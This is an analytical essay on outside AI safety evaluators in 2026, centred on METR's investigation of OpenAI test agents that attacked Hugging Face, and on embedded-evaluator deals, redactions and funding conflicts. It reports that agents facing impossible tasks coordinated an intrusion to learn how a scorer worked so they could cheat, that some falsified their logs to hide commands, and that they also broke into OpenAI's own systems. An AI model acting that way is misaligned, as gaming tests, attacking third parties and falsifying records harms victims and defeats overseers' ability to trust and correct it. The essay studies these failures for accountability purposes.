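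Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with the full written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and let them talk to nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

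METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks (ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be hacked in the intended way), so they looked for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Their reasoning showed that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the strings.

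The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Outsiders who knew only that Hugging Face had been broken into could not have learned any of this.

More data changed METR's understanding. It had planned two days at OpenAI, and on the first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword. METR then thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit it had 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. To check how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted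 for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

METR had more trouble with unreliable records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran in at least one step. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Any outside monitor that reads an agent's log has this problem, because its verdicts depend on the accuracy of the developer's record.

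METR could not examine the model behind the attack either. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had since shut down and encrypted. Investigators therefore couldn't examine its internal activity or rerun it with possible tasks or different instructions to see whether it would still attack. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained the model.

The agreed scope excluded several of the most important questions. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The scope also excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

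The three investigators had a week's work from 1,200 agents to review, and most of the transcripts were far too long for them to read. METR had no practical alternative to using AI, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its reports left out that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but was not confident that its investigators would have noticed.

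Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. METR says that, apart from what it notes in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, which are detailed and often embarrassing for OpenAI. The larger limitation is that METR could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to. Six of the seven questions closely match ones that METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

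### What only the developer can change

Only the developer of a closed model can change its training data, its training objectives, or the decision to release it. Outside tools have had some effect on all three, but mostly by giving the developer information it can choose to act on.

The clearest effects on training data involve open models. Goodfire, for example, traced weakened refusals to Ai2's preference data. With a closed model, a harness might reveal the same fault, but the developer would have to search for the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, including how training produced the behaviour. A day after publishing this proposal, METR agreed the scope of its own investigation with OpenAI,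 which did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

Public tests may have more influence on objectives. Developers advertise their scores, so they have a reason to train for what popular tests measure. A nonprofit that wrote a widely used honesty test could therefore affect models it had no access to. Bad tests also have effects, as ExploitGym's impossible tasks showed.

An evaluator can give a developer a reason to delay a model's release but can't require the delay. METR's work on GPT-5 improved the evidence about the model's risks, but OpenAI decided whether to release it.

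Some of the danger also arises before anyone outside the developer can install a safety tool. The July attack began inside OpenAI's own test, mostly with a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a guardrail on a clinic's chatbot could not have affected it. Hugging Face could defend its own systems and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the agents had already stopped the day before, for reasons METR could not determine.

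OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 4 July, agents overloaded the shared software store and it failed, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, reset the store and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face began their runs that evening or in the days after. An outside group with a perfect monitor could have warned OpenAI not to restart, but only if OpenAI had let the group monitor the tests.

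Nonprofits can offer their safety tools to developers, who could run a probe or guard on models that outsiders are not allowed to access. The developer would then decide when to switch it off. OpenAI deliberately turned off its classifiers that screen for hacking for GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests. METR did not investigate whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

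## Which path brings influence and credibility

A nonprofit that can't switch on a company's safeguards itself has to persuade the company to do it or a government to require it. It can do this by making software or tests that companies adopt, by offering a service that lawmakers decide to require, or by advising officials. Its staff and ideas can also move into the companies.

### Adoption of tools, models and standards

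Software use is the easiest kind of influence to count and the easiest to exaggerate. Ten thousand downloads of a safety library may come from one company whose servers fetch a new copy whenever an engineer changes the code. Someone who downloads a model may try it for an afternoon and delete it. Even a company that runs a tool every day may make the same decisions it would have made without it.

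ROOST's Osprey changed how Bluesky's safety analysts work, which is better evidence of toolmakers' influence than the 360 million people on platforms with open safety tools. Among model trainers, Ai2 has a comparable case in Google DeepMind's use of Olmo to investigate Gemini. Neither case proves that anyone ended up safer, but in both, what a nonprofit made changed how people at a company worked.

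Evaluators have had more success with policies than with software. METR helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and its *Featured Research* now lists an analysis of the elements that twelve companies' policies share. But in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and kept a policy with the same name, so counting the companies with policies would have missed the most important change in any of them.

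METR has also tested the systems that companies use to watch their own agents, which is about as close as an outsider gets to a company's daily practice. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR ran with Redwood Research and reported in October, also found new weaknesses.

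### The demand for outside checks in 2026

For years, evaluators asked companies for access and accepted whatever they were given. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says they were still in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry in August 2026. That changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and companies admitted to other incidents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he complained that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft before they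 fly.

On 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September, executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

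Two states have gone further than the accord on paper. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. Unlike the accord, an audit requirement would give evaluators work that a company can't cancel because it disliked the last report.

Nonprofits might not get that work. If six developers each needed a team of six for four months a year, the audits would take 12 person-years annually, which a few nonprofits could supply. But companies normally pay for their own audits, and METR does not accept compensation for risk assessments. It would have to do legally required work with donors' money, change its policy, or leave the audits to firms that charge. A state could avoid this by collecting a fee from developers and paying the auditors itself.

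The state of the science limits any auditor of AI models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn from a test how a model will behave outside the tested settings. There are also no rules for deciding whether a model is safe that are as widely accepted as the ones accountants use to check a company's books, so the first auditors will partly be writing the standard they apply.

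### What the companies have done since

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

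Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun to give METR, a nonprofit, employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

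Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some information. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic compared this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can choose its examiner and end the examination.

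OpenAI took until 16 November. It named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
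| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour, including adversarial tests | Anthropic pays its business partner |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Restricted contact with employees |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
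| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR, SecureBio and Transluce are nonprofits, while Accenture and Goodfire are companies. So far, a nonprofit has had the deepest access. That may not last if outside checking becomes routine, because a consulting firm can hire faster than a nonprofit that has to raise money first.

OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says their access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).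 If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, so an engineer with doubts about a safety test might prefer to say nothing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noted that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the four assessments but pointed out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An outsider with real employee access would probably check that first.

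### Whether evaluators can publish bad news

METR has repeatedly criticised companies it relies on for access to their models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. That month METR also published its first Frontier Risk Report, after four companies let it use their best internal models. The report concluded, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human knowing.

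A second dispute with Anthropic came in November, shortly before the company's planned public share sale. Anthropic's August risk report had assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

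METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. An investor might read faster progress as good news, so this estimate is a weaker test of METR's independence than the finding about the threshold, which is harder to use in advertising.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but a company that simply wanted to keep its methods from competitors would say the same. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers have METR's conclusion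 and a table of what it could not discuss, and must take much of the rest on trust.

Redactions can also be harmless. METR redacted its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, removing some details of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote that the redactions didn't affect the conclusions or the tone.

A simple calculation shows why the power to suppress findings matters even when an evaluator publishes nothing alarming. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that an evaluator would find it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator can publish freely, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to

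(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If companies can secretly suppress half of the bad findings, 60% of those with a problem will appear clean (the 20% the evaluator missed and half of the 80% it caught). A clean report then lowers the chance of a problem only to about 20%. This hurts honest companies too, because their clean reports no longer improve their reputations much.

If the evaluator can announce that the company removed something important, readers won't mistake a censored report for a clean one. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Transluce will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, following the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.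 These rights work less well if the company routinely redacts a lot for commercial reasons, because readers then can't tell which redactions hide embarrassing findings.

Evaluators had to fight for such terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI still imposes several restrictions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but not the public.

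Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what investigators examine. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) This is a fair objection to the word "independent", but METR's record shows that evaluators can publish a lot of bad news even under conditions a company sets. They still depend on what the company agrees to show them, and nobody outside knows how many requests companies have refused.

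Open weights remove part of this problem. METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement". It could download the models, test them and publish whatever it found. A nonprofit that persuades a company to release weights, or trains an open model itself, therefore gives every evaluator a model they can test without permission. The most capable internal models do not have open weights.

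### Who pays, and what they might want

METR's finances look sound by the standards of the field. It is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Companies give it free access to their models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. That is less than 1% of the new commitments, so a company would do METR little harm by charging for access. Withdrawing access would do far more harm, because METR can't buy it from anyone else.

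Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one fee, but it has a joint business with Anthropic selling Claude to clients, and a critical report could hurt those sales. METR has no such business. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

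Toolmakers can have larger conflicts of interest than evaluators. In May 2025, Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of that came from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue. Muhlheim warned that Firefox might not survive a ban on such payments. Mozilla campaigns against the power of large technology companies, but it was defending one of the deals that, according to the government, kept Google dominant.

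This doesn't show that Google directs Mozilla's work on AI. Mozilla chose Mistral's model for Firefox's assistant, and its criticism of rented intelligence applies to Google as much as to anyone. Google's influence is more likely to limit what Mozilla can support. For example, a law that weakened Google's hold on search might ruin Mozilla even if it were good for the web.

Ai2 has a narrower conflict of interest. Nvidia supplies about half the money for OMAI and profits when more people train models, so an Ai2 researcher might hesitate to argue that universities should buy fewer chips. But Ai2 has published Olmo Hybrid, which needs less training data and so would reduce demand for chips if others copied it. Nvidia also has little reason to care whether a paper makes OpenAI's or Google's models look bad. That gives Ai2 some freedom that Mozilla and ROOST (which Google helped found) may not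 have.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a funder

The nonprofit with the most money and formal power in this field is the one that trained frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year, about fourteen times what METR raised in its record half-year. It also owns a stake in OpenAI and controls the company's board. No nonprofit that builds safety tools has anything comparable, and a supporter of the 2015 plan could reasonably say that the nonprofit gained all this by training frontier models.

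The stake also creates the largest conflict of interest. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the Foundation's 26% would be worth about $260 billion, and a 1% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation $2.6 billion. One damaging report by an evaluator it funds could therefore cost it more than two years of such spending. The Foundation might fund that evaluator anyway, because it also has an interest in OpenAI avoiding a disaster, which would cost much more than 1%. But the evaluator would know where the money came from, and might choose a subject less likely to hurt OpenAI without being asked.

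Much of the good a billion dollars could do, such as funding medical research, doesn't involve this conflict. A toolmaker like ROOST could also take the Foundation's money to build software that finds child abuse material, because that work wouldn't require ROOST to judge OpenAI's models. But the evaluator METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, and that refusal would mean little if it took large grants from a company's biggest nonprofit shareholder. The Foundation could partly solve this by paying for an endowment once, with no power to take the money back or appoint the trustees.

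Formal nonprofit control did not prevent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from suing OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test these claims. If they are true, the nonprofit with the most power over a frontier developer did not use that power well enough, and an outside group with no power over the company did more to explain to the public what had gone wrong.

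### Whether one has to train strong models to be heard

People who favour training models sometimes claim that nobody listens to an organisation without a strong model of its own. The events of September partly support this claim. On 28 July, METR set out what a proper outside investigation of AI misbehaviour would require. Amodei published his essay seven weeks later, and within the month the head of OpenAI and the White House had taken up the idea. Every company that signed the accord trains AI models or sells the chips used to train them, most of them on an enormous scale.

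But a nonprofit could not have got a place at that table by training a good model two years behind the frontier. Ai2 trains models and was not there. Amodei's rivals had to take notice because he runs a leading AI company and because a promise from Anthropic made their own silence look bad. Few nonprofits could afford to reach that position.

METR is a strong counterexample to the general claim. It has never trained a frontier model, yet Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also spoken at the Senate. METR says it belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency NIST and to California's cybersecurity task force, works with Britain's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.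 Governments also consult the companies, but they know the companies have a commercial interest.

The reaction to METR's November assessment illustrates this advantage. Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up its research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that many people brought forward their forecasts for self-improving AI when METR reported much the same, and that he was surprised they had needed METR to tell them. They were probably right to wait, since a company about to sell shares has reasons to describe its progress as spectacular. It is less clear that the report changed anyone's conduct, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later.

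Yoshua Bengio also had influence before LawZero had a model to show. Before founding LawZero, he chaired the International AI Safety Report, which some thirty countries backed and whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Canada and Germany then backed LawZero before it had published any results for its guardrail. His reputation came from decades of technical research on neural networks, but the governments did not ask him for a frontier model first.

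Nathan Lambert takes the more moderate view that public voices on AI need technical work behind them. Bengio and METR both meet that standard. METR writes tests, reads thousands of transcripts and finds holes in monitoring systems, and its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's first condition for evaluators is expertise, which includes being able to notice when a test has gone wrong because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Somebody who had never worked with models would struggle to do that. Training a model and spending several years trying to break other people's models are both good ways to learn.

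Lambert argues that Olmo gave him something to talk about that he had made himself. This gives him more authority on questions about training, such as whether a university could reproduce a result from a published recipe, than on whether OpenAI's monitors work, because he hasn't seen them. Credibility seems to depend more on the subject than on the organisation, so a nonprofit should build whatever teaches it about the decisions it wants to affect.

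### Staff who move into companies

Companies recruit from both kinds of nonprofit. Ai2 lost much of its Olmo team to Microsoft, and evaluators leave too. Mikita Balesni joined OpenAI from Apollo Research, and Tomek Korbak joined from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also struggles to keep staff. Goodfire, a company that can offer its researchers shares, reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. A nonprofit can't give its researchers a stake in a sale like that.

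Losing staff is probably worse for a model trainer. Training a language model takes a team that has learned to run long, expensive experiments together, and it stops if enough of them leave. An evaluator with six people can replace one more easily, though it also has fewer to spare. But a researcher at an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI soon may write a gentler report about it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

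Recruitment can also bring a nonprofit's ideas into the labs, where they matter most. Somebody who has spent years testing models from outside knows what to ask for once inside. Balesni and Korbak worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's side. In October, OpenAI fired them and a third researcher for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. According to CNBC, both men believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. As quoted by thezvi, he also described hearing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already promised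 employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.
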